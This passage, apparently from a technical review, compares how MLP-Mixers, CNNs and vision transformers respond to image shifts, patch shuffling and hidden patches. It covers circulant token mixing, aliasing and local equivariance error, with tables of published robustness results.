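In the British Machine Vision Conference version of their paper, Yu and colleagues also replaced CCS with ordinary convolutions that apply a separate filter to each channel. Filters spanning 3 by 3 tokens, which mix only nearby tokens, reached 79.7%, within 0.1 points of ResMLP's unconstrained matrices. Filters spanning 14 by 14 tokens reached 80.2%.

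Yu and colleagues infer from the form of the matrix that CCS is "more robust to spatial translation", but they don't test the networks on shifted images in either version of the paper. They report accuracy, parameters and computation, and in the published version they add transfer to other datasets.

### Where the invariance breaks down

The inference has a gap even for cyclic shifts by whole patches. The 196 tokens come from a 14 by 14 grid, but the matrix treats them as a single line, read row by row. Counting from 0, token 13 is at the right end of the first row and token 14 is at the left end of the second. A weight meant for the right-hand neighbour therefore connects opposite sides of the image for 14 of the 196 tokens. A weight meant for the token seven columns to the right connects half of the tokens to the wrong row.

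A circulant matrix commutes with vertical shifts, because moving the image down by one patch moves every token 14 places along the line. It does not commute with horizontal shifts, as the small example above shows if its four tokens form a 2 by 2 grid with tokens 0 and 1 on top. A cyclic shift to the right swaps the two tokens in each row and turns x into (2, 1, 0, 0). An equivariant layer would return (5, 8, 3, 2), which is the earlier output with each row swapped, but C returns (7, 4, 1, 6). The average is still 4.5, because all columns of C have the same sum. With a nonlinear step before the average, the original and shifted images are no longer guaranteed to have the same average. If the step sets all values below 6 to zero, for example, the averages become 2 and 3.25.

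The repair costs no extra parameters. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers are Circulant Attention Learners*, describe the two-dimensional counterpart of a circulant matrix, a block circulant matrix with circulant blocks. For tokens at row r, column c and at row r′, column c′ of the grid, the weight is

$$W_{(r,c),(r',c')} = w_{(r-r')\bmod 14,\;(c-c')\bmod 14}$$

This matrix also has 196 free numbers, and multiplying by it is the same as a two-dimensional convolution with wrap-around borders. A Mixer with this matrix would be exactly equivariant to whole-patch cyclic shifts in both directions.

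Real shifts, however, are not cyclic. When a camera turns by the width of one patch, 14 tokens leave the image and 14 new ones enter on the other side. Even a perfectly equivariant Mixer then averages over partly different content. Its token mixing spans the whole image, so the new column affects every token in the first block. In a convolutional network, a small filter at first passes the new content on only to nearby positions. Michaeli and Soudry point out that earlier transformers with guaranteed invariance to cyclic pixel shifts fall short on shifts that imitate camera movement.

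CCS doesn't solve the problem of shifts smaller than a patch, because it leaves the patch embedding unchanged. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 cyclic shifts, including the zero shift. Only 196 of these move the image by a whole number of patches, and CCS guarantees equivariance for the 14 that are purely vertical.

Several groups have addressed the patch grid itself, though in transformers rather than Mixers. The methods of Ding and colleagues and of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compare the possible grid offsets for each image and choose the one whose tokens score highest on a measure such as total magnitude, so a shifted image yields the same patches in new places. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and averages its predictions over several grid offsets, which requires one pass through the network per offset.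 Michaeli and Soudry replace the patch embedding with a short series of convolutions and filter out the finest detail before each reduction in resolution. With similar filtering in the rest of the network, their small model took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

To be shift-invariant, a Mixer would need both an adaptive grid and two-dimensional circulant mixing. The adaptive grid turns a sub-patch shift into a whole-patch shift, but ordinary token mixing still applies different weights to the patches in their new positions.

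### The same shifts in a CNN and a vision transformer

ResNet-50 also reduces resolution with strides, but it uses five strides of two instead of one of 16. A one-pixel shift is less than one cell of the coarser grids, so even with wrap-around borders, the network would be guaranteed to be exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. These make up 49 of the 50,176 possible shifts, compared with 196 for a Mixer with two-dimensional circulant mixing.

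So if CNNs cope better with small shifts, exact equivariance can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that their features change less when the shift isn't a multiple of the stride. ResNet-50's first layer applies its filters at every second pixel. After any shift, it therefore applies them at points in the scene that are at most one pixel, horizontally and vertically, from points where it applied them before the shift. For the Mixer's patch embedding, this distance can be eight pixels.

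A ViT has the same patch embedding as a Mixer, so a one-pixel shift changes its tokens in the same way. The two differ when the image moves by a whole patch. In a ViT, the move matters only because of the position embeddings. A patch with embedding t that moves from place j to place j + 1 enters the first layer as

$$t + p_{j+1} \quad\text{instead of}\quad t + p_j$$

In a Vision Transformer, moving a token changes only the position vector added to it, and all later weights remain the same. A Mixer applies different weights to the token after it moves, in each of the twelve blocks.

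Some transformers use relative position encodings, which depend only on the distance between two tokens. Michaeli and Soudry hold that these preserve equivariance at the level of tokens, while Ding and colleagues list them among the parts that break it. The disagreement is probably about what happens at the image's borders. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary relative distances don't wrap around, so a cyclic shift changes the distance between tokens that end up on opposite sides of the image.

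Training can reduce the dependence on position in both architectures. Han, Li and colleagues plotted attention maps from DeiT, a ViT trained with heavier augmentation, and found several that closely resemble the two-dimensional circulant pattern, although nothing in the architecture requires it. They show selected maps and don't measure how common the pattern is. But when they forced the attention scores in the small DeiT to follow the pattern exactly, accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.7%. Training similarly produced the nearly repeating weights in ResMLP's early layers.

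## Are trained MLP-Mixers more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks?

Neither ResNet-50 nor an MLP-Mixer is exactly shift-invariant by design, so the effect of a small shift depends largely on what each network learns. After ordinary training on ImageNet, Mixers seem about as robust to shifts of a few pixels as CNNs of the same accuracy. They are probably less robust to longer shifts that their training did not cover.

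CNNs are less stable under small shifts than their design suggests. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that a one-pixel shift changed a CNN's top prediction on up to 30% of images. The highest rates came from shrinking each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placing it on a black background and moving it by one pixel. ResNet-50's prediction changed in 20% of these cases with weights from the PyTorch software library and in 29% with weights from the Keras library. When the researchers instead cut a square out of the full photograph, as in training, and moved the square by one pixel, the rates fell to 6% and 14%.

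Much of this difference comes from unfamiliar images. Even with the second method, the rate was close to zero for images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for the least typical ones.

### How aliasing magnifies a shift

Aliasing occurs when a layer samples a pattern too coarsely, so that fine detail looks like a coarser pattern. Take a row of eight pixels that contains three full waves:

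$$(1,\,-0.7,\,0,\,0.7,\,-1,\,0.7,\,0,\,-0.7)$$

A layer with a stride of two keeps every second value, which gives (1, 0, −1, 0). A single wave across the row would give the same four numbers. If the row moves one pixel to the right, with wrap-around, the layer keeps (−0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which is that single wave moved three pixels to the left.

In general, f evenly spaced samples can represent at most f/2 waves. A pattern with n waves appears as

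$$\mathrm{Alias}(n)=\begin{cases} n \bmod f & \text{if } (n \bmod f) < f/2\\ (n \bmod f)-f & \text{if } (n \bmod f) > f/2\end{cases}$$

In the example, n = 3 and f = 4, so Alias(3) is −1, which is negative and is why the direction reverses. A Mixer's patch embedding takes 14 samples across the image, so any detail finer than seven waves aliases unless the learned filters remove it. ResNet-50's first layer takes 112 samples, so its limit is 56 waves.

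The standard remedy is to blur before sampling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, into two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, and the second discards most of the results. BlurPool inserts a blur between them:

$$\mathrm{MaxPool}=\mathrm{Subsample}\circ\mathrm{Max}\quad\rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Subsample}\circ\mathrm{Blur}\circ\mathrm{Max}$$

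This would be enough in a linear network, but nonlinear steps create new fine detail. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency, and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and GELU have similar effects. Azulay and Weiss give a small example with a single bright pixel:

| | Original | Shifted by one pixel | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 |
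| After blurring | (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0) | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value | (0, 4, 4, 0) | (1, 6, 1, 0) | 8 and 8 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | 0 and 6 |

The blur keeps the sums equal through the sampling step, but the threshold then makes them differ. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, CNNs with BlurPool still changed their predictions about 15% of the time when the photograph was much smaller than in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, a CNN without downsampling was perfectly invariant, but this design requires too much computation for large images.

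The problem still appears in recent CNN experiments. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that the accuracy of networks based on VGG, an older CNN, varies periodically with the shift and recovers when the shift is a multiple of the pooling size.

### Measuring the error and assigning it to layers

A test with whole-pixel shifts misses some aliasing, and it doesn't show which layer is responsible. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, therefore measure how fast the output changes as a shift begins. Let T_t shift an image by t, using interpolation for fractions of a pixel. The Lie derivative of a network or layer f is

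$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\,T_{-t}\,f(T_t\,x)$$

Here T₋ₜ moves the output back, so the derivative is zero if the output simply moves with the input. Class probabilities have no position, so for a whole classifier this step drops out. Local equivariance error (LEE) is the average squared size of the derivative over images, divided by the number of outputs K:

$$\mathrm{LEE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2}{K}$$

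Like ordinary derivatives, the Lie derivative follows a chain rule. If layer h feeds into layer f, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal{L}f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x)$$

where df describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. Suppose that each layer has a single output, that h has an error of 0.2, and that f triples small changes and adds an error of −0.1. The total is then 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. In a deep network, each layer's contribution is its own error multiplied by the response of all later layers.

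Gruver and colleagues also prove that aliasing contributes directly to this error. A wave with amplitude H in a row adds an amount proportional to

$$H^2\,(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n)^2$$

which is 16H² for the three waves in the example above and zero for any pattern that the sampling preserves.

In ViTs and Mixers, the patch embedding contributed more to the error than any other layer, as expected from its stride of 16. The nonlinear layers, including LayerNorm and the perceptrons, contributed the rest fairly evenly. In CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. These attributions are averages over only 20 images. They give the size of each contribution but not its direction, so contributions can cancel and their sizes can add up to more than the total error.

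### The study of 410 classifiers

Gruver and colleagues computed the error for 410 trained classifiers, including MLP-Mixers, ResMLPs and gMLPs. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower error. Among equally accurate models, they found no significant difference in error between CNNs, transformers and Mixers. The same was true for small rotations and shears.

Their explanation is that all three families use similar components that cause aliasing, so convolution gives a smaller advantage than expected from its equivariance. Large, well-trained networks can learn much of the remaining stability from augmented images.

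The result is evidence against Mixers being much more sensitive than CNNs. But the collection contains far fewer MLP-based models than CNNs or transformers, so a moderate difference could go undetected. Gruver and colleagues also compute the error from class probabilities, so it depends on the classifier's confidence, which training recipes affect.

Two further checks address part of this concern. One measured how often the top prediction changed after a 10-pixel shift, which doesn't depend directly on confidence. The other averaged the change in output over random shifts of up to five pixels. Both gave similar trends. But for a model with 16-pixel patches, all these shifts are shorter than one patch, so they only partly test the effect of the Mixer's position-specific token mixing.

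Training often mattered more than built-in protection against aliasing. BlurPool reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, larger datasets and newer training methods could reduce it further. A better training recipe for ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, gave a reduction comparable to BlurPool's. That recipe relies on Mixup and on CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and neither has an obvious connection to shifts. A large ResMLP also became more equivariant when the same architecture was trained on more data.

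What the networks learned did not fully carry over to new images. The error was higher on test images than on training images, and highest on tissue slides and retinal scans. CNNs and ViTs showed similar increases, so convolution gave no clear protection on unfamiliar data. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding about untypical photographs.

### One-pixel shifts of the camera

Shifman and Weiss (2024) report less reassuring results in *Lost in Translation*. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop inside a 256-pixel image, so that one column of pixels left the view and another entered. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed visible in every crop.

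For each model, they measured consistency, which is the probability that a random shift leaves the output unchanged. They also used a stricter measure that counts an image as stable only if no allowed shift changes the output. They computed both measures for the predicted label and for the internal representation. The representation counted as changed if a different image became its nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class.

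The table gives the share of images for which a one-pixel shift changed the model's output. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image–text pairs, and DINOv2, a transformer, was trained on a large set of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-L is a modern CNN, and AFC is a CNN designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Changed outputs (%) | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift |
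|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 29.0 | 62.8 | not given | not given |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7 | 34.4 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0 | 43.0 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DINOv2 | 15.2 | 37.6 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| AFC | 3.5 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Shifman and Weiss describe the representations of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 as changing significantly for about 40% of images, and AFC as failing 11% of the time. Both figures refer to the nearest neighbour under the worst shift, which is a demanding test because a tiny change can decide between two almost equally close neighbours. Labels were much more stable.

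Shifman and Weiss's comparison of the plain ViT and ResNet-50 is harder to reconcile with Gruver and colleagues' results. The ViT's representation changed more often than ResNet-50's, although both models have about 76% accuracy, which Shifman and Weiss measured differently for each. They didn't test a Mixer, which has the same kind of patch embedding as the ViT.

### Why an average derivative and a worst-case shift can disagree

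LEE averages over images, which can hide a few very sensitive ones. Suppose that in one network a shift changes every image's class probability by 0.02 per pixel. In another, it changes the probability by 0.2 per pixel for 1% of images and has no effect on the rest. The mean squared change is 0.0004 in both cases, but only the second network is likely to change many labels after a one-pixel shift.

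The worst-case measure also gives each image several chances to fail. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 2.4% of images. If the eight possible one-pixel shifts acted independently, at least one of them would change the label on

$$1-(1-0.024)^8\approx 18\%$$

of images. The measured figure is 6.6%, so failures must be concentrated on fragile images that change under several different shifts.

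*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports a similar gap for five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 4–8% of answers on average, but 11–24% of images had at least one changed answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) finds a worst-case rate of 16–17% for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B.

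Finally, a derivative describes only the beginning of a shift. Suppose that the probability of the correct class varies with the position of the patch grid as

$$p(t)=0.5+0.4\cos(2\pi t/16)$$

The derivative of the probability is zero at t = 0, yet the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after a shift of eight pixels. Shifman and Weiss did see such oscillations in DINOv2's output as they moved an image, and they attribute them to the model's non-overlapping patches. Averaging the derivative over many images would include some in the steep parts of the curve, but it wouldn't show how far the probability eventually falls.

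The type of shift can reverse a ranking. Michaeli and Soudry compared a plain ViT with XCiT, Swin and CvT, three transformers with more image-specific structure. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy when they moved the crop by up to six pixels, but it did better than the other three when they used interpolated shifts of at most one pixel. The interpolated shifts are close to what LEE measures, while the moving crop is the kind of shift that Shifman and Weiss used. The LEE results and Shifman and Weiss's results could therefore both be right about patch-based models.

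### Shifts longer than a patch

*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) covers longer shifts and includes an MLP-based network, ResMLP, which Gunasekar chose over the Mixer because ResMLP was slightly more accurate in initial trials. The study compares ResMLP with ResNet-18 and with CaiT, a vision transformer, on small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

For the CIFAR experiments, Gunasekar placed each 32-pixel training image in the centre of a uniform 48-pixel canvas, enlarged the result to 224 pixels and trained the networks from scratch. Test images could sit anywhere on the canvas. The largest shift was eight original pixels in each direction, or about 37 pixels at the network's input, which is more than two 16-pixel patches.

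Without augmentation, the worst shift reduced accuracy by about 10% for CNNs and by as much as 30–50% for the other architectures. Position-specific weights plausibly explain ResMLP's drop. During training, the outermost patches contained only padding, so the network could not learn to use objects there. A CNN applies the filters it learned in the centre to the rest of the canvas.

Augmentation closed most of this gap. The full recipe combined random shifts of up to four original pixels with RandAugment, random erasing and Mixup. With it, all the networks handled larger shifts than those used in training, though ResMLP remained the weakest. On TinyImageNet, where the combined horizontal and vertical shift never exceeded eight pixels in training, ResMLP was stable up to about 14 pixels, CaiT up to about 20, and the CNNs up to the maximum of 32.

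Another of Gunasekar's experiments qualifies the link between accuracy and equivariance by showing that higher accuracy alone does not make a model robust to shifts. With all shift-related augmentation removed from the full recipe, CaiT still reached 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.4% without any augmentation, but neither CaiT nor ResMLP became much more robust to shifts. Some of the stability of the models in the 410-classifier study probably comes from random crops, which are standard in ImageNet training.

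Other comparisons leave out Mixers and disagree about transformers:

- *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) tests shifts of up to 64 pixels. Networks with convolutional mixing kept the same label more often, and the one with global attention did worst.
- *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports consistency above 75% for ResNets and only 29% for a sparse MLP, which is a different architecture from a Mixer. It also finds ViTs less shift-invariant than a group of large ResNets.
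- Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, found that a large ViT lost no more accuracy than four CNNs would predict. They made this comparison at a shift of exactly 16 pixels in each direction. For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, such a shift preserves the content of most patches, so it is an unusually easy case.

### Alias-free and shift-equivariant patch models

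More recent work shows that patch-based networks can be made much more stable with little loss of accuracy. Michaeli and Soudry trained three versions of the small XCiT transformer on ImageNet: the ordinary model, one with an adaptive grid and one with their filtered, alias-free design. The adaptive grid uses adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), a method that *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced for CNNs. The shifts in the table are cyclic.

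| XCiT-Small | Clean accuracy (%) | Same prediction, random whole-pixel shift (%) | Same prediction, random half-pixel shift (%) | Accuracy under worst shift of up to 6 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| APS | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 |

APS guarantees invariance only for whole-pixel shifts, while the alias-free network also handles half-pixel shifts well. It was also the most robust of the tested models under realistic camera shifts, although its design doesn't guarantee this. Ding and colleagues report an even larger problem in Twins, another transformer, whose accuracy fell from 80.6% to 62.4% after shifts of a few pixels. Their adaptive grid made Twins' predictions fully consistent.

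Large-scale pre-training has not removed the effect of the patch grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* tests DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on tasks such as labelling every pixel and matching points between images. Averaging over four grid positions improved the main score in every setting. Most gains were modest, and on street scenes, averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave about half the improvement with the same amount of computation.

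Shifman and Weiss propose a method that leaves the network unchanged. A fixed scoring rule selects one smaller crop from the image, and the classifier receives only that crop. If the image moves slightly, the rule usually selects the same content again. For an n-pixel image, a k-pixel crop and shifts of up to Δ pixels, an idealised rule selects the same crop under every allowed shift with probability

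$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 91%. In practice, DINOv2 then predicted the same label under every one-pixel shift for 98.8% of images, up from 93.5%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

The same method should work for an MLP-Mixer if the crop is enlarged to the network's fixed input size. But the alias-free and grid-selection studies of 2025 and 2026 focus on transformers, and the latest published test of a Mixer's shift consistency appears to be the one by Gruver and colleagues from 2022.

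## What happens when patches are shuffled or hidden?

A shift moves all the patches of an image together, while a shuffle gives each patch a new place. Researchers have used shuffling in two kinds of experiment. In one, they scramble every training and test image in the same way and check whether a network can still learn. In the other, they train on ordinary photographs and scramble only the test images. A patch shuffle provably doesn't affect an MLP-Mixer in the first experiment, but nothing in the Mixer's design protects it in the second.

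### Learning from images scrambled in one fixed way

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on three versions of the JFT-300M images. The first was unaltered. In the second, they shuffled the 16×16-pixel patches and rearranged the pixels within every patch in the same way. In the third, they shuffled all pixels across the whole image. They used the same permutations for every image, then measured how well a linear classifier performed on the networks' features when fitted to five ImageNet images per class.

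The Mixer's accuracy curves for the first two versions coincide, while the ResNet did much worse on the second version than on the first. When pixels were shuffled across the whole image, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. These must be relative losses, because a ResNet-50 pre-trained on JFT-300M reaches only 73.7% on ImageNet even after full fine-tuning, so it could not lose 75 percentage points.

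The coinciding curves follow from the architecture. Let p be the list of pixels in a patch, E the patch embedding, and Q the permutation within patches. A network that learns the embedding E′ = EQᵀ produces the original tokens, because

$$E'(Qp)=EQ^{\top}Qp=Ep$$

Now let P reorder the patches, so that the token table X becomes PX. LayerNorm treats each token separately and simply passes the new order on. If the network learns the token-mixing weights W₁′ = W₁Pᵀ and W₂′ = PW₂, with the output biases reordered to match, the token-mixing step gives

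$$PX+W_2'\,\sigma\big(W_1'\,P\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)\big)=P\big[X+W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)\big)\big]=PU$$

The result is the original table U in the new order. For example, if a hidden unit multiplies patches A, B and C by 5, 2 and 7, and the patches always arrive in the order C, A, B, a unit with weights 7, 5 and 2 computes the same sum. Channel mixing treats all tokens alike, and the final average ignores their order. Every Mixer that works on normal images therefore has a counterpart that gives identical outputs on the shuffled ones. This counterpart should be just as easy to learn, because the random initial weights are not biased towards any order and the optimiser treats all positions alike.

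A global permutation is different because the model applies the same embedding to all 196 patches. After the permutation, the top-left pixel of one patch might come from the sky and that of the next from a wheel, and no single E′ can undo this. A plain perceptron can, since it has a separate weight for every pixel. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a plain perceptron learned handwritten digits almost equally well with and without a fixed pixel permutation, and it outperformed a CNN on the permuted digits throughout training.

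The table shows which rearrangements leave a network's attainable or actual accuracy exactly unchanged.

| | CNN | ViT | ViT without position embeddings | MLP-Mixer | Plain perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed patch shuffle, in training and testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed pixel shuffle shared by all patches, in training and testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed global pixel shuffle, in training and testing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
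| New patch shuffles at test time only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

A ViT can adapt to a fixed patch shuffle by learning its position embeddings in a different order. Consistent with this, *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) finds that pre-training on patch-shuffled images harms a small ViT much less than a CNN.

The Mixer's 45% loss roughly indicates how much it gains from patches of neighbouring pixels, a benefit that training on 300 million images did not replace. Vision transformers also depend on this grouping. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a fixed permutation built from 25,000 swaps of pixel pairs reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B by 25.2%, while removing the position embeddings reduced it by 1.6%. Tolstikhin and colleagues used different training data and a different accuracy measure, so the two results don't show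 whether the Mixer or the ViT copes better with shuffling.

The Mixer's advantage over convolution also appears outside classification. *MixerFlow* (2023) adapts the architecture to estimate how probable an image is. On CIFAR-10, fixed shuffles harmed the adapted model far less than they harmed models based on Glow, an older design that relies on the order of pixels.

Yet Mixers benefit from a regular arrangement of tokens. *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) studies Mixers whose blocks combine randomly chosen entries of the token table instead of whole rows and columns. Shallow versions were less accurate than ordinary Mixers, but deeper ones caught up. When the researchers changed one block at a time in a four-block Mixer, accuracy fell mainly when they changed the first block. The researchers suggest that ordinary token mixing in early blocks can pick up relations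 between neighbouring patches, while later blocks in a deep network combine all the tokens anyway.

### Shuffling patches only at test time

A trained network can't adjust its weights to a new shuffle, so the result depends on whether its existing weights care about order. In a ViT without position embeddings, they don't. Reordering the tokens reorders the rows and columns of the attention matrix A and the rows of the value table V, which gives

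$$(PAP^{\top})(PV)=P\,(AV)$$

Each token receives the same update as before, only in a different position, so the average over tokens doesn't change. A class token doesn't change either, because it also combines the patches without regard to their order.

An ordinary ViT loses this exact invariance through its position embeddings. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, point out that shuffling the patches is equivalent to shuffling the position embeddings. For a Mixer, shuffling the patches is equivalent to leaving the image alone and replacing the token-mixing weights in every block with

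$$W_1P \quad\text{and}\quad P^{\top}W_2$$

ViT-B/16 has 196 × 768 = 150,528 position-embedding parameters for its patches, which happens to equal the number of token-mixing weights in one of Mixer-B/16's twelve blocks. Shuffling the patches therefore matches 150,528 learned parameters with the wrong patches in the ViT and twelve times as many in the Mixer.

A single linear token-mixing layer would ignore patch order only if its matrix had one value a on the diagonal and one value b everywhere else. Each output token would then be a multiple of the corresponding input token plus a multiple of the sum of all tokens, so the layer would treat all other patches alike. Training on photographs is unlikely to produce such weights in a Mixer, and ResMLP's early layers learn local filters, which have a very different structure.

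Qin and colleagues pre-trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned it on 384-pixel images, and tested it on shuffled images. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 57.8% when they shuffled 32-pixel pieces, a 12 by 12 grid aligned with the network's own patch borders. With 24-pixel pieces, which cut across the network's patches, it fell to 32.9%, while a comparable CNN scored 9.2%. Qin and colleagues attribute part of the ViT's tolerance to its non-overlapping patches, which stay intact when the shuffled pieces align with them. The 24-pixel pieces are also smaller, however, so misalignment may not fully explain the ViT's larger drop.

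Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, that DeiT models kept more accuracy than CNNs on shuffled images. Accuracy was highest when the shuffle used the network's 14 by 14 patch grid, and a DeiT without position embeddings was even less sensitive to shuffling. A shuffle that matched a Mixer's patch grid would also leave each token's content intact, but the Mixer would then apply token-mixing weights learned for a different position.

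These comparisons don't show that convolution itself makes a network fragile. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested people and networks on 800 ImageNet images from 16 broad categories. With a 3 by 3 grid, a ResNet-50 trained with basic augmentation kept 83% of its original accuracy. The table gives the results for a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.

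| | Share of original accuracy kept, 6 by 6 grid (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 65 |
| Humans | 76 |

A better training recipe more than doubled the share that the same architecture kept. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) reports a similar effect in modern CNNs, which tolerated shuffling about as well as vision transformers after training on images with patches inserted from other images.

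No published study appears to test an MLP-Mixer on patches shuffled only at test time. Burgert and colleagues include ConvMixer, which remained strongly dependent on local shape, but ConvMixer is a CNN despite its name. VMamba is loosely comparable to an MLP-Mixer because it processes patches along fixed scanning paths and so depends on their order. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024), VMamba's accuracy fell faster than the Swin transformer's as the patch grid became finer.

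A Mixer's architecture suggests that it would lose more accuracy than a ViT with the same training. Its accuracy would not necessarily fall to chance, because skip connections carry each patch's own content forward and channel mixing works the same way in every position. The comparison with a CNN is harder to predict because it depends on how position-specific the Mixer's learned weights are.

### Hiding patches

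Naseer and colleagues divided images into a 14 by 14 grid and hid randomly chosen patches by setting their pixels to zero. With half of the patches hidden, DeiT-S reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters, fell to 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of patches hidden.

They also removed patches according to their importance, using the attention of DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, to separate the main object from the background. The transformers again did better than the CNNs. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on clean images to 75.5% with a random half of the patches hidden. It scored 68.1% and 71.3% in the two tests that removed half of the salient or half of the non-salient information, though the paper's caption is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which test. Each half is measured by attention, and half of the foreground information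 can lie in just 10% of the pixels, so the two tests may hide very different amounts of the image.

ResNet-50's accuracy collapses more because of what the black squares do to its early layers than because information is missing. Naseer and colleagues found that zeroing 25% of the features entering its first stage reduced accuracy to 0.14%, while zeroing 75% of the features just before the final average left it at 73.6%. Convolution combines visible pixels with the black pixels next to them, so black squares scattered across an image create many artificial edges. In a ViT or a Mixer, black squares that match the patch grid don't change the embeddings of the visible patches.

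Newer CNNs cope far better. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compares several families on ImageNet images that nearly all the models classify correctly when nothing is hidden:

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 96.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| 50% hidden, 16-pixel patches | 2.4 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
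| 80% hidden, 16-pixel patches | 0.5 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% hidden, 8-pixel patches | 0.6 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 88.4 |

ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, matches the ViT when half of the image is hidden in 16-pixel patches, and outperforms it when the hidden patches are smaller. Smaller hidden patches damage most of the ViT's tokens, while 16-pixel ones remove some tokens and leave the rest intact. Swin, whose input patches are only 4 pixels wide, loses much less accuracy. A Mixer with 16-pixel input patches embeds them as the ViT does, so it should have the same weakness.

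Naseer and colleagues checked for such effects by varying the grid and by misaligning the holes with the transformers' patches. The transformers kept their advantage over ResNet-50, but it shrank with a coarse 4 by 4 grid, and the large ViT lost much of its accuracy when the holes were misaligned.

Training also affects how well a network tolerates missing patches. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that augmentations that remove patches, and pre-training a network to fill in hidden patches, greatly improved this tolerance in both a small ViT and a ResNet-50. The ViT still kept its accuracy better than the ResNet-50 as more of the image was removed.

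For all-MLP networks, the most useful figures come from a defence against adversarial patches, small regions that an attacker can fill with any content. *PatchCleanser* (2021) places square masks at 36 positions on an image and counts how often a network classifies the image correctly under every possible pair of masks. The count uses clean images, so it also measures worst-case tolerance to hidden regions. One of the three networks is ResMLP-S24:

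| Accuracy (%) | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResMLP-S24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 82.3 | 84.8 | 80.2 |
| Correct under every pair of masks about 56 pixels wide | 58.4 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| Correct under every pair of masks about 69 pixels wide | 50.0 | 59.0 | 50.7 |

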